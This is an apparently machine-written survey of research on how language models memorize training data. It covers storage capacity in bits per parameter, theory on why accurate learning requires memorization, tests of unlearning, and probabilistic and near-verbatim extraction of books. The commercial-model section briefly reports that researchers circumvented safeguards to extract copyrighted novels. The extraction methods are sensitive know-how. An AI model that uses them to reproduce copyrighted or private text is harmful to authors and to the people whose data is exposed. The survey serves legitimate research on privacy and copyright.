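# Keeping specific memorized facts out of AI model weights while keeping general capabilities

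## What it means for a model to memorize a fact

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text. Training gives it general skills that carry over to new material, such as reading, reasoning, writing code and following instructions. It also leaves the model with specific information, such as passages from novels, the dates of battles or the name of a private person's employer. The skills and the specific information are stored in the same set of numbers inside the model. Publishers, people who want their personal details removed and governments worried about weapons knowledge all have reasons to want some of that information taken out, and they would mostly like the skills to stay. Testing whether this is possible first requires some definitions.

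### How a sentence leaves a trace

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple computing units. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that each set how strongly one unit influences another. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which "time" should have the highest probability. A separate procedure uses the probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A chatbot's whole answer is produced by repeating these steps.

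Training uses the same prediction. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, measures how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, and it uses general text. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round that adjusts the pretrained model, for instance so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions after it.

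Each training update changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next update, for an unrelated sentence, changes many of the same weights again. Training therefore never writes a sentence to a location from which someone could later delete it. There also isn't room to keep everything. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens for every weight.

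Models memorize facts through repeated exposure. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented people and places. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the passage's facts jumped, then fell as training continued on ordinary text. Ten exposures, 100 training steps apart, produced a cumulative gain that had partly faded by the end of the run. Identical repeats raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain also faded faster, so the two finished at about the same level.

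How strongly a model memorizes a text also depends on the size of the training corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained matched models with and without inserted texts, repeating some of those texts up to 256 times. Texts repeated the same number of times were memorized less strongly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer detectable in the final model by the paper's measures, even though no one had tried to remove them.

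### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay because the parties to copyright lawsuits were using "memorized" in different senses. They define a model as having memorized a piece of training data when someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The model regurgitates the data when it outputs such a copy, and this counts as extraction if the user intended it.

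The New York Times, in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, showed GPT-4 continuing the openings of Times articles for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI replied that prompting of this sort was misuse. If OpenAI is right about the newspaper's intent, the correct word is extraction, but the answer to whether the model had memorized the articles stays the same. The continuation was not in the prompt, so it had to come from the weights. (Cooper and Grimmelmann go on to argue that such a model is itself a "copy" in copyright law's sense.)

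Memorization is a property of the weights, while extraction and regurgitation are events in the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google holds scans of whole books but shows searchers only small snippets, and it permanently withholds certain snippets and pages that remain in its database. Similarly, a filter between the model and the user may stop regurgitation completely without changing what the model has memorized.

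Their definition suits texts. It suits facts less well, because a fact has no fixed wording to copy. For facts the useful sense of memorization is broader: storage in the weights of information about particular training data, beyond what general patterns would predict. Morris and colleagues turn this into a quantity. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general patterns, and ask how many bits the trained model saves in writing the item down:

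memorized bits = log₂ max(p_model, p_ref) − log₂ p_ref

Here p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the item. A model scores zero if it gives the item no higher a probability than the reference does. Suppose the reference has no information about a person's birthday and gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. Recording the right day then takes about 8.5 bits. If the trained model gives the right day a probability of 0.9, recording it takes only about 0.15 bits, and the model has memorized the difference, roughly 8.4 bits.

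### Why a correct answer does not prove memorization

A model that gives somebody's email address correctly may have stored the address, guessed it from a pattern or inferred it from other information, and the output looks the same in each case. Arithmetic is a clear example of inference, since a model can add two numbers without having seen that sum before. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that an email address is nearly as easy to work out when the prompt contains the person's name and the address follows the usual pattern of first name, last name and domain.

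A model can also reproduce text word for word without having memorized it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) has a separate category for boilerplate, which a model can rebuild from its template. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models still completed some sequences exactly after researchers had filtered those sequences from the training data. These included a calendar's run of weekdays and dates and the row of letters in an alphabetical index.

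Inference can go well beyond filling in a pattern. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and unnamed places, each labeled only "City" followed by a random number. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, though nothing in the fine-tuning data had identified the city.

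*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures memorization by testing a model on text from its training period and on similar text it cannot have seen, then counting only the excess matches in the first set. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 10. The match rate was 7.54% for 5,000 passages from before the end of the training data and 1.84% for comparable passages written afterwards, where any match is a false positive. Predictable text therefore accounts for about 24% of the apparent extraction rate.

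Reproducing a longer passage is much better evidence of memorization. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 produces a particular 10-token run about 35% of the time, but a 50-token run only about 0.5% of the time. In the Wikipedia test with 50-token continuations, the reproduction rates were 0.74% for training text and 0.04% for the unseen text.

Where a test yields a graded score instead of a yes or no, the same researchers rank the suspect passage against N unseen passages, the controls, and compute

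p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that the model predicts hardly any unseen text as well as the tested text. The result is reliable only if the control texts were not in the training data. A recent book that quotes an old poem, for example, contains text the model may well have been trained on.

Researchers disagree about how reliably extraction shows memorization. Morris and colleagues argue that output alone doesn't prove it, because people can coax a model into producing almost any string. Cooper and colleagues accept that premise but think the general distrust of extraction goes too far. Coaxing can't explain the result if training text is easier to extract than unseen text, though the test doesn't show memorization if both are equally easy. That seems right, so extraction is good evidence when someone has made this comparison.

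Cooper and colleagues treat a failed extraction test as no evidence against memorization, because a passage can be clearly more probable than unseen text and still be too improbable for the model to generate in practice. For some books, the probability of comparable unseen prose never exceeded 10⁻²¹. Generating a passage with that probability at least once, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

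### Texts, facts and fields

A rule that requires a developer to keep "this material" out of a model could refer to a particular text, a particular fact or a whole field of knowledge. A novelist who objects to copying cares about a text. Someone who wants a home address removed cares about a fact, however it is worded. A government worried about engineered pathogens cares about a field, including skills and connections that may not appear in any single document.

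Research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, makes similar distinctions. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) separates methods that remove the influence of chosen training examples from methods aimed at a concept such as Harry Potter. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes a range from information that appears literally in the training data to information a model can derive from it, with capabilities at the far end. These boundaries are loose, but there is direct evidence that success with one target does not automatically carry over to another.

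In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on realistic documents about invented events and then asked questions about those events. They report that models often learn a fact without memorizing any document that states it. Surprisingly, structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, while varied documents helped more. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained only on paraphrases of invented biographies could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, their larger paraphrase-trained model did better when given only a name than the model trained on exact duplicates. A developer could therefore prevent every word-for-word copy of a biography and still leave its subject's details available.

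When Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a reasoning test, into training data and later posed them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose. The models had learned the text in one format but couldn't use it in another. A model can also memorize one fact from a document and not another, since models did not retain occupations, email addresses and identification numbers equally well.

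The unnamed-city experiment shows that a model can still learn a fact after every statement of it is deleted from the training data, if the rest of the data implies it. This makes a whole field harder to remove than a single fact such as a birthday, because the remaining data can imply a field's contents in far more ways. On the other hand, a method that removes a field by damaging all closely related knowledge might work tolerably for pathogens but be useless for one person's address.

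### The Napoleon sentence

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference between general and specific knowledge with the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio ..." The general knowledge is that Napoleon had a mother, who gave birth to him at some place and time. A model without that knowledge could not make sense of anybody's biography. The specific knowledge is the date, the town and the names, which the researchers propose to keep in a database outside the weights.

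They call knowledge general if it transfers to other contexts and specific if it doesn't, and they say the distinction is not merely one of frequency. Napoleon's birthday appears on many web pages but is still specific, because knowing it doesn't help with anyone else's. A private person's birthday is specific for the same reason, although it may appear on only two pages.

Some of these facts are harder to sort than they first appear. Napoleon's coming from Ajaccio is a specific fact, but Ajaccio's being in Corsica is ordinary geography, with uses unrelated to him. "Bonaparte" can be partly inferred from the son's surname. A model without the year 1769 could still estimate the birth to within a few decades from the coup of 1799 and the battle of Waterloo in 1815. It is unclear whether the rule forbids only the exact date or any good estimate of it.

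Whether the measure in bits counts Napoleon's birthday as memorized depends on the reference model. If the reference contains only calendars, the date counts as memorized. For real text, though, Morris and colleagues use a larger model trained on much broader data as their reference. A model like that would probably output the birthday correctly, so the date would count as general knowledge.

In practice, a person or a program has to decide which knowledge to store outside the model. Zhao and colleagues use a second language model to mark facts as an entity, a relation and a value. In the example they give it, the values to look up include Beyoncé's date of birth, her nationality and the fact that she is a singer. Knowing that someone is a singer supports many more ordinary inferences about them than knowing their birthday does. The researchers say that the field still lacks a systematic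 way to decide which knowledge to store externally.

### A form of the question that can be tested

A test divides material into a forget set, which the model should not know, and a retain set, on which its performance should not fall. Removal succeeds if performance is low on the forget set and unchanged on the retain set, and an outsider can confirm both. The retain set has to cover general capabilities as well as material closely related to what was forgotten. For example, if the forgotten material concerns Napoleon, someone must decide which set should include the question of what century he was born in.

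A low score on forgotten facts should be judged against the score of a model that never saw them, which may be above zero because such a model will sometimes guess correctly. TOFU, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues use, consists of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. It compares the altered model with a second model trained only on the retain set, and the two should be statistically indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues warn that a very low forget-set score may only reflect general damage. However, a test that finds no difference on the 200 forgotten questions doesn't prove that there is none. For a large commercial model, a second pretraining run for each deletion would also be prohibitively expensive, so the ideal comparison will rarely be available.

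It is even harder for an outsider to confirm that a fact is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods mostly act on the last stage of the model, which turns its internal state into words. The model can then stop giving an answer that its internal state still contains. An outsider who can only ask questions would see a good forget-set score whether or not the fact remained. With access to the weights, the outsider could examine the internal state or run a relearning test, which trains the model a little further to see whether the supposedly absent knowledge comes back faster than a model could learn it afresh. One well-controlled extraction is enough to show that a fact is still there, but the strength of the evidence for its absence depends on how many different attempts to recover it have failed.

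## How much a model can store, and why training makes it store details

Morris and colleagues measure, in bits, how much of each item a model has memorized. The sum over a training set is the total amount the model has memorized, and the model's capacity is the highest total that any training set can produce. A model with spare capacity could store a great many details, including unwanted ones, whereas a model with too little would have to drop most of them anyway.

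### Counting bits with random strings

To keep general patterns out of the count, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Recording one token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a whole string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

For a whole dataset X, the quantity that corresponds to their score for one item is what they call unintended memorization:

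mem_U = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Here H, the entropy, is the average number of bits needed to write X down, given whatever appears after the bar. Θ̂ is the trained model, and Θ is the process that generated the data, which replaces the reference model. For random strings, the first term is 704 bits times the number of strings.

The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, using OpenAI's GPT-2 architecture, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized the small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached a limit of about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are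 lower bounds, since a better training procedure might produce weights that hold more.

With real text, a model can learn patterns instead of memorizing. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text after removing all duplicates. As the dataset approached the model's capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse, but once it exceeded capacity they improved quickly, a sequence known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest this may happen because a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and the shared information generalizes. With the largest datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so successful extraction was no longer evidence of memorization. The ratio of capacity to data also predicts how well membership inference, a test of whether a text was in the training data, will work.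 However, the extraction result depends on removing duplicates. A real corpus repeats famous passages many times, and an average over passages that each appear once provides little evidence about the repeated ones.

Limited capacity can't fully explain generalization either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained very small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some had more than enough capacity to memorize the training examples but still learned the general rule straight away. At that size, learning the rule took less training than memorizing an equivalent amount of random data. In larger models, memorization was faster and usually came first.

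### Why other estimates are lower

In earlier work, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that models can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. One person's details carry 47.6 bits, excluding the name. They counted only the bits in names and details, not the stock wording around them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached 2 bits per parameter at their best and never exceeded 2.3. At 100 occurrences, the best figure fell to about 1.

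Song and Ye's figure is 0.785. They measured capacity to calibrate their arithmetic experiments, using models with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example was four random tokens followed by one random label, worth under 7 bits. Their training settings also worked against memorization, because strong weight decay kept shrinking the weights towards zero and dropout switched off random parts of the network at each step. Song and Ye describe the result as an amount their models achieved, not as an upper limit for the design.

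Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that transformers stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when trained on strings of 100 random binary digits. They made some strings far more common than others, as some words are in a language. With their settings for the deeper models, the most common string appeared more than four million times and the rarest about 40 times, which meant that much of the training repeated strings the model had already memorized.

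If training explains the low figures, better training should raise them. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for the best training settings and showed each fact to the model up to 40,000 times. Their facts were random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France". With every parameter counted, their larger datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure despite up to 40 times as many exposures. They argue that earlier work underestimated capacity, because the width of network they needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but this leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate row of weights for every entity and makes up 99% of the parameters at their largest size.

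| Study | What the models memorized | Training on each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | Hundreds of repetitions or more | 3.5–3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | Up to 40,000 repetitions | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures; 100 exposures | About 2; about 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 repetitions, with strong weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |
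| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | From about 40 to over 4 million repetitions | 0.5–1 |

The gap between 2 and 3.6 is harder to explain. Part of it probably comes from scoring. Morris and colleagues count every bit saved, even on a string the model has only partly learned, whereas Basareh and colleagues require a model to get every fact right. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) illustrates the effect on random strings that also carry 704 bits each. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of weights added to an already trained model, and calls this a lower bound because training was short and the measure ignores partly learned strings. None of these studies measures strings and facts by the same method, so facts may also take more room. For facts, the better-supported figure is about 2 bits per parameter after thorough training.

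### What fits in an 8-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, far too little to store most of the text verbatim. Suppose that general knowledge of English lets the model encode an average token in 2 bits. If it used its whole capacity for this, it could store 14.4 billion tokens word for word, which is only about 0.1% of the corpus but still equivalent to 144,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

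Facts take up much less room. A date of birth within a known century is one of about 36,500 days, so storing it takes roughly 15 bits. The same 28.8 billion bits would hold 1.9 billion such dates, and even at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold just over a billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

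These estimates are upper limits, extrapolated from much smaller models that had little else to learn. For an obscure fact, the number of times it appears in training probably matters more than the space available. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, useful text made up one token in eight and the rest was junk. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. A private person's birthday that appears on two web pages would fit easily, but two appearances may be too few for the model to learn it.

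However, larger models may memorize even facts that appear rarely in their training data. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen, because the models had become better at memorizing in general. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after training on them once (they counted a string as memorized if 90% of its digits were correct). Training on thousands of strings in an identical format is about the best practice for memorizing another, so a web page may need a quite different number of repetitions.

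### Why accuracy can require memorization

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a reason why training would fill a model's spare capacity with details. Suppose a model is learning to label photographs of animals, and its training set contains one picture of a strange-looking bird. The bird may belong to an uncommon type that will appear again, in which case remembering its label will help, or it may be an oddity that never recurs. One picture isn't enough to tell which. A model that ignores all such pictures will get the uncommon types wrong, so the most accurate policy is to memorize them all, including the oddities.

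Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few of them common and a long tail of them rare. The degree to which a learning algorithm A memorizes the label of example i in a training set S is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i]

so a label counts as memorized if the model gets it right only because that example was in the training data. The main theorem, applied to singletons, the examples that are the only one of their subpopulation in the training set, is

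expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average share of future data that comes from a subpopulation with exactly one training example. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. About 17% of the examples are then singletons. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is itself about 15% when there are ten classes.

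The result holds only if a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations just common enough to appear about once in the training set. It also assumes that the learner isn't given the subpopulations' frequencies in advance and can't infer the label of an example that is the only one from its subpopulation by using the other examples. Labeling one member of a subpopulation correctly must also help the learner label the others.

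A label is usually a small piece of information. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that for some tasks an accurate learner has to retain nearly whole examples. One task is a simplified version of language modeling. Each of many sources has its own hidden string of d random binary digits, and a training example gives the source's name, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next digit. The test gives another beginning, of a different length, and asks for the digit after it. If the learner has seen a source only once, any digit in that example could be the answer, so it has to keep them all. A learner whose error is within ε of the lowest possible must retain on average at least

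(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

of such an example. Here (d + 1)/2 is the example's average length and h is the binary entropy function, which is zero at zero. For a learner within one percentage point of the optimum, the minimum is about 86% of the example.

The role of irrelevant details is clearer in their second task, where the learner sorts examples into classes. Each class fixes a few features and leaves the rest random. A single example doesn't reveal which features are fixed, so the learner has to retain the random ones too. A training document that combines a useful pattern with somebody's phone number could present the same difficulty. These theorems apply to any learning algorithm, so a better training method can't get around them while the assumptions hold.

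Those assumptions are demanding because the learner must not know the hidden strings or fixed features beforehand, and it must see many sources only once. When there are as many examples as sources, and all sources are equally common, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their source. With many more examples than sources, no source appears only once, and the amount of irrelevant detail the learner needs falls. The proofs also treat the sources as unrelated, although facts about the world, such as Napoleon's birth year and the date of Waterloo, are often connected. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification but expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

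A more important limit for keeping facts out of a model is that both arguments measure accuracy on the same mixture of data the learner trained on, including rare items. A model without private people's birthdays will do worse on questions about them, but that doesn't matter to a developer who wants those questions to go unanswered. The theorems are an obstacle when one rare example contains both something to keep and something to leave out, such as the only specimen of an unusual legal form, filled in with the parties' names. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests another drawback to preventing memorization, since memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

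### When the model can look facts up

Feldman's and Brown and colleagues' arguments assume that everything the learner keeps from its training data is stored in the trained model. If the model can also use a database, the lower bound applies to the weights and the database together, and the weights can hold a very small share of the information.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove this for facts made up of a name, an attribute and a value. Without a database, the number of parameters P has to satisfy

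P ≥ (number of names / b) × Σ log₂(number of possible values)

where b is the number of bits in each parameter and the sum runs over the attributes. The minimum therefore grows in proportion to the number of facts. With a database, they construct a model whose size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values. The model copies the name from the question into a query, then copies the database's reply into its answer.

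They also trained small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, both with and without a database. Without one, each additional fact required about 8 more parameters. The facts carried 7.8 bits on average, so the models stored just under 1 bit per parameter, in line with the lower estimates above. With a database, the required model size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, the models memorized the database they had trained with and did badly when given a new one, even though they had been trained to write queries. A database therefore removes the need to memorize facts, but a model may still memorize them if there are few enough.

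*T1* (2025) applies Brown and colleagues' bound to checking whether a sum is correct and finds that the required memorization falls to zero when a tool does the checking. Addition is a fairly easy case, since a model could learn the rule instead of memorizing a table of sums. A birth date can't be derived from a rule, so Houliston and colleagues' result is more useful here.

Lookup works well in their experiments because every question names the person and the attribute. Brown and colleagues' sorting task doesn't provide such a key, so a system would have to search for the stored example most like the new one. Nearest-neighbor programs already keep their training set and search it this way. The phone numbers would still be in the system, but in separate records that an operator could find and delete.

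## How much verbatim text can be extracted

A model's capacity limits how much text it can memorize. Researchers find out which texts it has memorized by trying to extract them. The amount they extract ranges from almost nothing for most books to nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

### Testing one passage

The standard test splits 100 consecutive tokens from a training text in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words), called the prefix, and has it generate 50 more. Extraction succeeds if these exactly match the second half, called the suffix. The model usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so it writes the same continuation every time and one attempt is enough.

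Greedy decoding can miss text that chatbots would produce, because they often draw each token at random from the more probable ones. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were all the model's first choice, but the next was only its second choice. Greedy decoding went wrong there and never returned to the text. When the model drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, it had a 16.2% chance of writing the whole suffix correctly.

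Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token, given the prefix and all the correct tokens before it. The tester can find p without generating text, because running the model once over the real passage gives all 50 factors.

Small differences in per-token probability compound quickly. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a 50-token passage appears in 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. At 0.90 per token, it appears in 0.5% of attempts, as noted earlier, and a 100-token passage appears in about 0.003%.

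The number of attempts needed follows from p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so obtaining the passage at least once with probability q takes

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For 95% confidence, that means 7 attempts at 0.98 per token and about 580 at 0.90. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't set a number of attempts that counts as safe, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A stock phrase that appears on the second attempt may not matter, whereas a credit card number could do harm even if it took hundreds.

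### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that Meta used in training its Llama models. The researchers drew 100 titles at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

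A 100-token window moved through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A suffix counted as extracted if the model would produce it in at least one attempt in a thousand (p ≥ 0.1%). Its tokens need an average probability of about 0.87 to reach that threshold (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

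The threshold is strict. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. For one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even 10⁻¹⁵.

At the 0.1% threshold, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively complete for *1984*. The table compares coverage at three higher thresholds for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

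| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

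All three models had both books in their training data. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage even in Llama 3.1 70B, though many had more than 10%. Coverage also differed greatly between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B but 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. However, it isn't known whether the DeepSeek and Qwen models were trained on Books3.

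The tester supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every 50 recovered, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could extract the text. To test extraction without this help, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. They added only chapter headings, where the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested.

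### What word-for-word tests miss

An exact-match test rejects a continuation that has one extra space. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts any continuation within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the real suffix. A passage's near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these continuations.

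Adding up the probabilities of all near-verbatim versions directly is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens out of 50. Repeated sampling can estimate the sum, but it is slow, since a passage near the 0.1% threshold needs about 100,000 samples for a reliable figure.

Very few continuations can be probable, because a token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half. A continuation that departs from the first choice ten times has a probability of at most 1/2¹⁰, just under 0.1%. The researchers can therefore use beam search as a shortcut, keeping only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. Adding the probabilities of the near matches it finds gives a lower bound on the total probability of a near match, and takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. For one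 passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of writing the exact suffix and at least a 72% chance of writing it with five or fewer edits.

On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the choice of test changed the extraction rate by a factor of four:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

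The near-verbatim test with probabilities found more than four times as many passages as the standard greedy test. Rates stayed near zero for articles written after the training data ended, so the looser near-verbatim test wasn't merely picking up predictable prose.

For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the new method found 4,324 extractable passages, of which the exact test missed 1,606, or 37%. For 1,289 of the missed passages, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because, at some step, the correct token was not among the 40 the model could choose from. The differences from the book's text were often trivial. One passage, with a near-verbatim probability of 78%, differed only in the spacing after a dash. A developer who tests only for exact matches will therefore underestimate how much of a book users could obtain.

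Even the near-verbatim test misses some memorized text. In later work comparing training text with unseen text, Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, though, someone could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or at least 18.7% if small edits are allowed. They propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that both shows evidence of memorization and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

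### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model online usually don't give users its token probabilities, so outsiders have to judge extraction from the text alone. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the start of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when simply asked, while the other two did so only after the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

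Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book's words that reappear in long, closely matching passages in the right order. A program first finds every word-for-word match and joins neighboring matches separated by no more than two words. It discards anything shorter than 20 words, joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, and then keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Words in the gaps don't count towards the total. These rules exclude scattered phrases that two texts share by chance, but they also exclude some real extractions, such as passages that the model wrote out of order.

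The researchers recovered more than 94% of each of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, which are still under US copyright, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. The best run for each model recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words.

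Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each one and took each figure from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the remaining book its weights contain. The researchers picked most of the 13 books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. They showed that long extraction was possible from commercial systems with safeguards in place, but did not measure how common it is across books in general.

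### Repetition, size and prefix length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on a sample of training passages that overrepresented heavily repeated ones. The share they could extract rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of repetitions, and of the prefix length. A tenfold increase in model size, for example, raised the share by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't simply better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

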